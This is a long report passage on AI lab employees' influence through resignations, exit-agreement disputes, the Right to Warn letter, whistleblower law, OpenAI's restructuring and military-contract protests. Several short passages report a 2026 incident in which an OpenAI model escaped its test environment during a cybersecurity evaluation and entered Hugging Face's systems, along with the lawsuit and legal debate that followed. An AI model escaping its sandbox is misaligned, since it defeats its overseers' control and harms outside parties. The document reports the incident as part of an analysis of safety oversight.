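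Leike did not get what he had asked for. There is no sign that OpenAI restored the 20% compute commitment or created another team with the same job and a protected budget. Altman and Brockman thanked him and described a different approach, which emphasised testing models in development much more than theories for controlling future ones. In September 2024, OpenAI reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together. Some of the AGI Readiness team's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI closed in February 2026.

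Safety researchers who are spread across a company work closer to the models and can influence them earlier. But nobody then has the standing to demand chips for research that won't help a product, which was Superalignment's main difficulty after Sutskever left.

### What leaving achieved

The departures did make information public. Before May 2024, outsiders knew about the 20% promise but could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. Leike's posts gave reporters a named critic, and five people backed up his account anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. Former employees could also speak to politicians. In August, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith". The governor still vetoed the bill the next month.

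Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, where they could continue alignment research. Their move strengthened a rival, which should have given OpenAI a reason to treat its remaining researchers better, but the damage was hard to see in its finances. In October, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, almost twice its valuation in the share sale at the start of the year.

The researchers who left also gave up most of their bargaining power by resigning one by one, which gave managers vacancies to fill or leave empty but no offer to accept. In November 2023 the staff had threatened to leave together unless the board met a specific demand. In 2024, as far as anyone has disclosed, nobody made a comparable threat over the chips or the testing schedule. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said. Fourteen researchers who threatened to resign together unless OpenAI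 supplied the promised chips might have got some of them, because chips for a small team would have cost less than replacing all fourteen.

The safety-minded employees who stayed had fewer allies. Kokotajlo warned that people at a company judge which views are reasonable by what most of their colleagues think, and OpenAI was now hiring heavily from large technology companies and for sales and product jobs. Some employees told Kahn and colleagues that they welcomed the change. They hoped for less conflict with the departure of coworkers they considered too worried about safety and too reluctant to release anything.

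## Exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and whistleblower law

Some of the people who left OpenAI quietly in early 2024 had a contractual reason not to speak out. The company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising it, and threatened to cancel their vested equity if they refused. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the arrangement on 17 May 2024, the same day Leike published his complaints about safety.

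### OpenAI's exit papers

According to the passage of Piper's article quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement lasted for life and forbade people to reveal that it existed. People who signed and later broke the terms could also lose their equity.

The secrecy made the other terms more effective. Outsiders could not tell whether a researcher who left without comment was content or bound by an agreement not to criticise the company. Former employees could not warn friends still at the company about the terms. Piper later reported that in two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people in that position would sign whether or not they had criticisms, because few would value the right to criticise a former employer at millions of dollars.

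Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this put nearly $2 million in equity at risk. He estimated on LessWrong that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept it in the end, but he had no way to know that when he refused. Because he had not signed, he could also say publicly what he had been asked to give up, which people who had signed could not safely do.

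The day after the article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the apology, including the line "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Within days Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity and bore Altman's signature. The signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it does not prove that he lied, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

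OpenAI then told Piper that it was contacting former employees to release them from the agreements. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had made the same promise in return. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that OpenAI had not said it would contact everyone, and that anyone it left out would still be unable to complain. Jacob Hilton, who had left a year earlier, said publicly that he had signed only to keep his equity.

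This is one of the clearest cases of employees changing what a lab did. OpenAI had used the terms with successive departing employees and would presumably have continued, and no regulator or court had intervened. The company reversed itself in about a week, after one person refused to sign and others gave a journalist the documents. Nobody has reported that it brought the threat back.

But OpenAI gave up very little. It had never cancelled anyone's equity, so the change cost it no money and delayed no product. Keeping the terms might have hurt it more. The news caused an uproar among employees, including some with no particular interest in safety, and recruits would value an offer less if the company could later cancel half of it. The demand to drop the terms protected colleagues' shares, so it drew support that a call for a slower release might not get.

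### Anthropic's agreements

At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the site within days that the company had put such terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish added that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

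Anthropic's version was milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who turned down the severance kept everything they had already earned. The secrecy was still a problem, and McCandlish conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Anthropic started removing the terms two weeks after the Vox article, so the exposure of OpenAI probably prompted the change, although Anthropic said only that the terms conflicted with its mission. That October it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself.

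### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their argument was that labs know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak obligations to share it with governments and have strong financial reasons not to. Until governments can supervise the labs properly, they wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked labs to commit to four principles:

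- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by interfering with vested equity.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
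- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signers accepted that employees should first try a good anonymous channel once one existed, but until then they wanted to be free to take their concerns to the public. A company has legitimate reasons to resist this, since each employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and the leaked information might help a competitor or a criminal.

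Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The other five former OpenAI employees, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, gave their names, as did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

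The Right to Warn letter had only thirteen signatories, most of whom no longer worked at a lab. They could not threaten a strike or a mass departure, and they did not try. The letter mattered mainly because of what they knew and because OpenAI's exit agreements had just become a public example of the problem it described.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment to the New York Times. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely accepted the first of the letter's four principles, at least on paper, but no lab has accepted the fourth.

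OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that it had done so only after the press exposed its exit terms. Publishing a policy lets outsiders check who reads the reports, whether former staff can use the channel, and what the company promises to people who use it, but it doesn't show whether the channel works. An employee's report may go to the same managers who made the decision, and the GPT-4o testers were already able to tell Murati what they thought.

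### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Very few laws limit what an AI company may build or release, so an employee can be right about a serious danger and have no violation to report. A lab that tests a model for one week when its testers want four has probably done nothing illegal. OpenAI also broke no safety law when it withheld chips from the Superalignment team.

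The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees. Private-sector protections tend to apply to one industry or one kind of wrongdoing. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, contrasts AI with nuclear energy and aviation, where workers have clearer protection.

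The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, the act has therefore given its staff some protection if they report that they believe the company has misled investors about safety. It would not protect them for reporting a danger that the company has honestly described in its prospectus.

In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

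### State and European law

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects public and private employees who report violations of any law to a government agency or inside their company, and it bars internal policies that prevent such reports. LawAI (2025), a legal research group, pointed this out to the state's AI advisers. Most of the leading American labs are in California, so the law covers a large part of their staff, but only when they report violations of law.

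SB 53, in force since January 2026, added protection for employees who warn of danger without identifying a broken law. Under the text the California Legislature passed, an employee can report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe there is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, not counting lost share value. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

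The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, or a product engineer who happens to see an alarming test result. An employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper.

The protected group has strong rights, however. The law bars labs from making contracts that stop these employees from reporting, rather than only refusing to enforce such contracts. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on any investigation, and must share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing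 evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

The law would probably not have helped the people who tested GPT-4o in May 2024. It covers employees like them, but they expected the model to pass, so they could not easily claim to foresee a catastrophe. Another part of SB 53, which protects reports that a lab has broken the act's own rules, might have helped them more. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If OpenAI had skipped a test that its framework promised, a tester could have reported that without showing that anyone was in danger. This protection depends on what a lab chooses to promise, which gives labs a reason to promise less. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also concludes that the law does not go far enough.

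New York, by contrast, removed whistleblower protections from its RAISE Act. The original act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Hochul and the legislature had agreed to revise it, and the March 2026 amendments deleted that entire section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. It requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, which employees could presumably use, but it adds no protection for those who do.

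New York's general whistleblower law is unusually broad and makes up for part of the loss. As published by the New York State Senate, it protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice breaks no law. It also protects employees who object to such a practice or refuse to take part. It covers every kind of job and has no threshold of 50 casualties. An engineer in a lab's New York office may therefore have more protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

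The EU's Whistleblower Directive also ties protection to violations. It protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It applies to contractors, job applicants and unpaid trainees as well as employees, and it requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The focus on breaches matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so someone who thinks a lab has ignored such a risk can report that as a breach. But most of the people who build these models work in the United States, and it is uncertain how much the directive would help them if their employer dismissed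 them there.

### The federal bill

The controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps, according to LawAI. In May 2025 Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to regulators, the attorney general, Congress or people inside the company.

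Under the bill, a whistleblower who won a case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover the Hugging Face example much more clearly than SB 53 does.

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two organisations have urged the Senate committee responsible to take it up. The Senate and House versions are still pending, according to Smulison. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A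 separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

Sayidali and colleagues want the bill changed before it passes. Their main complaint is that it would stop companies from enforcing silencing agreements against whistleblowers but not from imposing them. This matters because an agreement can silence people without being enforced. If Altman is right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat in its exit papers was enough to keep people quiet. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, already prohibits companies from imposing agreements that impede reports to the SEC, whether or not they enforce them, and one case ended in an $18 million penalty. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements on these grounds.

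The bill also leaves out some outsiders who test models. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so a lab could apparently cut off an unpaid academic, or an evaluator on a non-profit's payroll, who found something embarrassing. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also warn about gaps for contracted evaluators and for employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap is odd because the states have passed most of the AI safety rules that an American lab could break.

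The text does not mention equity. It bans discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which a court might or might not extend to cancelled shares or exclusion from a tender offer. Suppose a lab dismissed the engineer from the earlier example, who earns $300,000 a year and has $1.5 million in unvested equity, and the engineer won the case two years later. If the court counted only salary, double back pay would be $1.2 million plus interest, less than the lost equity. Reinstatement or further damages might make up the difference, but a court could find a private company's shares too speculative to value. Valuing the shares is less of a problem at Anthropic, whose shares now have a public price, than at OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence that would explicitly make cancelling equity illegal retaliation.

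## Staff and former staff against OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 no American regulator was responsible for making OpenAI develop AI safely, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over its legal structure because a charity controlled the company. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in that state. When OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, former employees tried to persuade these officials and a federal judge to block the plan.

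### What OpenAI planned

The nonprofit's board had controlled the business since 2019 and had a legal duty to put the mission first. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and any profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The corporation would run OpenAI, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

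OpenAI argued that it could not offer investors and recruits ordinary shares, as its rivals could. Some recent investors had negotiated the right to get their money back with interest if OpenAI did not simplify its structure, according to a company court filing quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays reports that investors had balked at nonprofit control since the board fired Altman in November 2023. If those reports are right, the board's one attempt to use its power over Altman gave investors a reason to want that power removed.

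### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit to block the restructuring, to accept a friend-of-the-court brief. They wanted the nonprofit to keep control. The group included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, and most of its members had worked on AI safety or policy (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

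Former employees could describe what OpenAI had told its staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported that the company had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who worried about safety, and that some of them had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reported that Altman had called nonprofit governance "critical" at a staff meeting in late 2020, around the time Anthropic's founders were leaving. This suggests that OpenAI had benefited from its promise of nonprofit control, which it now wanted to drop.

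One of the twelve, Todor Markov, also wrote in a sworn declaration that Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements and that OpenAI's charter had been "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic people. Markov's account calls for some caution because he had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. He said his filing had nothing to do with supporting Musk.

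OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, which was also a public benefit corporation. That is a reasonable criticism, but Anthropic had never told donors and recruits that a charity would control it. The former employees' supporters claimed only that OpenAI had committed to a higher standard, not that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

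The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief, saying that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. Courts normally want facts from witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine, so a brief was the wrong way to present the inside knowledge that made the former employees worth hearing. The judge had earlier accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) concerned a question then before her, whether to halt the restructuring while the case went on.

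Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, did testify when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI had completed the restructuring more than six months before the verdict.

### The letters to the attorneys general

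On 17 April, six days after the brief was filed, the Not For Private Gain letter went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy and ethics adviser, signed it with nine other former employees. Five of those nine had also joined the brief, so seventeen former employees took part in one or both. The other signatories included law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

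They asked the officials to stop the restructuring and preserve six safeguards. These included the cap on returns, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI built, and the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. They also wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff, budget and expertise, because the existing safeguards had not kept managers from trying to remove them.

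The letter contained little inside information and relied mostly on public material, such as Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, when he listed most of these safeguards as reasons to trust OpenAI. The former employees gave the argument credibility and probably helped to identify what officials should ask. An attorney general could demand answers that outsiders had no means of getting, and the letter listed thirteen questions, including whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring and what had changed since Altman's testimony.

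On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, and the cap on returns would be dropped. OpenAI said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many AGI companies.

Hedley and four others, mostly lawyers, wrote to the attorneys general again that month. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean little more than the right to elect directors, who would still have to balance the mission against profit. Only large shareholders could sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and in more than a decade no reported case had enforced such a purpose. The five asked that the new company's founding document include a duty to put the mission first, and that either the nonprofit have real powers, including the power to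 fire directors and executives, or there be some other independent enforcer.

In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*. The report compiled hundreds of sources on broken promises, conflicts of interest and Altman's conduct, according to *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that it called for reforms to ensure ethical leadership and public accountability. It was mainly a compilation, and it was useful because it made insiders' scattered complaints easy for officials and journalists to find.

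No current employee signed the brief or either letter, and no group of current staff campaigned publicly against the plan. Signing would have meant accusing their employer in front of a judge or a law officer. Current employees were the people best placed to threaten OpenAI, but they also had a financial reason to want at least part of the restructuring, because the old cap limited their profits as well as investors' and the new plan gave everyone ordinary stock.

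### What the attorneys general obtained

California signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that Delaware would not object to the restructuring either. The main terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are:

- The nonprofit's board appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
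- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release, even of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change of control, and senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

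The second term comes close to what Hedley's group had asked for in May but is narrower. They wanted the mission to come first in every decision, whereas the directors can still weigh profit when an issue does not concern safety or security. Many decisions involve both safety and profit. In May 2024 the GPT-4o testers wanted more time, and managers reportedly wanted to launch before Google's conference. Under the new rule, directors could have considered the lost publicity if they had treated this as a scheduling question, but not if they had treated it as a safety question. The rule also applies to directors, and executives make most launch decisions without asking them.

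The nonprofit's power to remove directors has a weakness, since the directors would mostly be removing themselves. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported Hedley's observation that the two boards were identical except for Kolter. The agreement required one more director to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, counted nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still on both boards.

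Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to overrule the chief executive and OpenAI's employees forced it to back down. The restructuring agreement does nothing to prevent employees from doing so again.

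### What the nonprofit lost

The restructuring removed the cap on returns, and with it most of the nonprofit's claim on profits if OpenAI became enormously successful. Altman had defended the cap in 2019 by saying that AGI might capture so much of the world's future value that it was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, puts the nonprofit's stake in the new company at 26%.

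Whether the caps or a 26% stake would pay the nonprofit more depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps totaled $500 billion and that investors and employees were paid up to their caps before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $4.5 trillion under the caps but $1.3 trillion from the stake. If OpenAI paid out only $400 billion, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the caps and $104 billion from the stake. The two arrangements would pay the nonprofit the same amount at a total payout of about $676 billion. The nonprofit therefore gave up money in the extreme outcomes, which the cap was meant for, in exchange for money in ordinary ones. TheZvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that this was a terrible trade, since most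 of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

The nonprofit also lost its exclusive control over AGI. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed both letters, called this a "poignant loss" on 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* podcast, though he thought the attorneys general had won major concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the result as still contrary to OpenAI's mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. Markov said the result was better than he had expected.

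### Who deserves the credit

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for OpenAI's May 2025 reversal. OpenAI needed them not to object, and they had started work long before the former employees wrote to them. Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that Bonta's investigation took a year and a half. Delaware attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Neither Jennings' announcement nor the California agreement mentions former employees, though officials tend not to share credit.

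OpenAI announced the reversal eighteen days after the first letter, but the letter probably wasn't the main cause, since the company had been negotiating with two states for months. Musk's takeover bid may also have influenced the decision. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off the bid. The nonprofit's control now rests on similar special shares, so OpenAI had a reason of its own to keep some form of nonprofit control. Other campaigners were also involved. Encode had gone to court in December 2024, and Bracy, who campaigned separately, claims to have got California to intervene.

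Former employees may have had more influence on the final terms than on the reversal. In May they explained why voting control alone would not be enough, and the October agreement addressed two of their main points, the directors' duties and the power to remove directors. Even this influence is uncertain, because Delaware had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser who could have spotted the same gaps. On the evidence available, the former employees strengthened a case that officials were already pursuing. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the demand for nonprofit control, so they did face some constraint, but they conceded little. They kept the new company and removed the cap on investors' returns, a change investors had reportedly made a condition of their funding.

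### Why informing an official can work

The former employees had already left, so they lacked the usual bargaining power of threatening to resign. When employees make that threat together, the company's expected loss grows with the number who might leave. But if an official blocks a transaction, the company loses the same amount however many insiders the official has heard from. One person with a decisive document can therefore matter more than hundreds of signatures, while seventeen people who tell the official nothing new mainly add credibility.

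Going to an official helps insiders only if that official has power over the decision. Charity law gave Bonta and Jennings power over OpenAI's structure, but it would not have given them the same power over a lab that had never been a charity. It also did not help the Superalignment team get its chips in 2024, when no official seems to have taken up the matter. Insiders also cannot control what an official does with their information. Bonta's settlement committed OpenAI to staying in California and emphasized jobs and tax revenue, which had little to do with the former employees' concerns.

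But an official with legal power over a company may still not know what is happening inside it. California sued OpenAI and its nonprofit in November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted documents. It also quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI. SB 53 may now protect a safety employee who tells Bonta's office what the redacted passages contain.

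## Protests over military contracts and resignations over products, 2024 to mid-2026

The former OpenAI employees could write to an attorney general because charity law gave that official power over the company. Google employees who objected to its military contracts had no official who would block the contracts for them, so they had to pressure their own managers. Between 2024 and 2026 they tried sit-ins, several letters, a campaign aimed at one executive and finally a union.

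### Sit-ins, dismissals and the DeepMind letter

On 16 April 2024 Google employees staged sit-ins lasting nearly ten hours at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They wanted Google to end Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people for trespassing, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, as Alba and Love reported in *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (2024). Google said the protesters had physically impeded colleagues and refused to leave. One protester said they had left as soon as they were asked and had not obstructed anyone.

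The organisers, No Tech for Apartheid, said Google dismissed more than 20 others the following week, including bystanders. Quartz reported that Google confirmed a second round of dismissals. Google kept the contract. Occupying an office is more provocative than signing a letter, and Google had not dismissed people just for signing the Maven petition. But four employees had already accused Google of firing them for organising against its work with US border authorities and for other workplace advocacy.

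A month after the sit-ins, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter, seen by TIME, about military contracts. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a body to keep such users out in future.

At a staff meeting in June, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. This was a weak answer, because several Google workers had told TIME that the company could see little of what governments did with its cloud. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands.

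The signers may have been writing to people who lacked the authority to agree. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they secured a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. But they failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and after DeepMind merged with another Google AI team in 2023, Google's cloud business sold DeepMind's models along with its other products. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more". The following February, Google dropped the pledges that the signers had wanted it to uphold.

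### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the US Defense Department was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department gave the company until Friday 27 February to drop both limits. Legal experts told Nolan that the law still allows what amounts in practice to mass surveillance, because the government can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it.

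As the deadline arrived, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses. The Decoder first counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported a total close to 900 by 10 March. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that a coalition of unions and other worker groups had made a similar appeal to Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

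OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits and said its contract protected them, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Staff objected, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

This is the only contract known to have changed after the staff protests of these years. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, told Nolan that it seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the text. Customers, who could easily cancel their subscriptions, also deserve some of the credit. OpenAI kept the contract, so it probably gave up little by making the change.

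### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms themselves, so their employees did not need to overrule them. A little evidence suggests that staff opinion made the leaders firmer. A press report earlier that February cited an unnamed source on unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon, and leaders who expected resignations would have had another reason to refuse. But the two limits were already in the contract, and nobody has described a staff petition or ultimatum. The letters from Google and OpenAI employees came too late to cause the refusal. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) noted that Anthropic had already restated its position when they appeared.

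*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who described Anthropic's staff as more "Dario-pilled" than people elsewhere, meaning more devoted to Amodei and the company's mission. A rival's employee is not the best source, but if the description is right, Amodei mostly influenced the staff rather than the reverse. Their support still mattered, because Amodei could fight the government without also fighting his own engineers, which Altman could not do.

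Anthropic had not refused all military work. During the dispute it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google withdrew from the same contest on 11 February after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Google set up its ethics review after the 2018 Maven protest, so the employees who protested may deserve some credit for the withdrawal.

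### How Google signed

When Anthropic sued the government in March, employees of rival labs filed a brief supporting it. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had asked Dean to sign the brief, and describes the campaign behind the request in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner had decided that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but that it might care about ten people it could hardly replace, and that Dean alone might be enough.

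Turner and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition urging Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's two lines. Turner then used vacation days to write 25 pages of alternative contract terms, including a review body appointed by the chief scientist. He proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis passed the document to two senior policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment.

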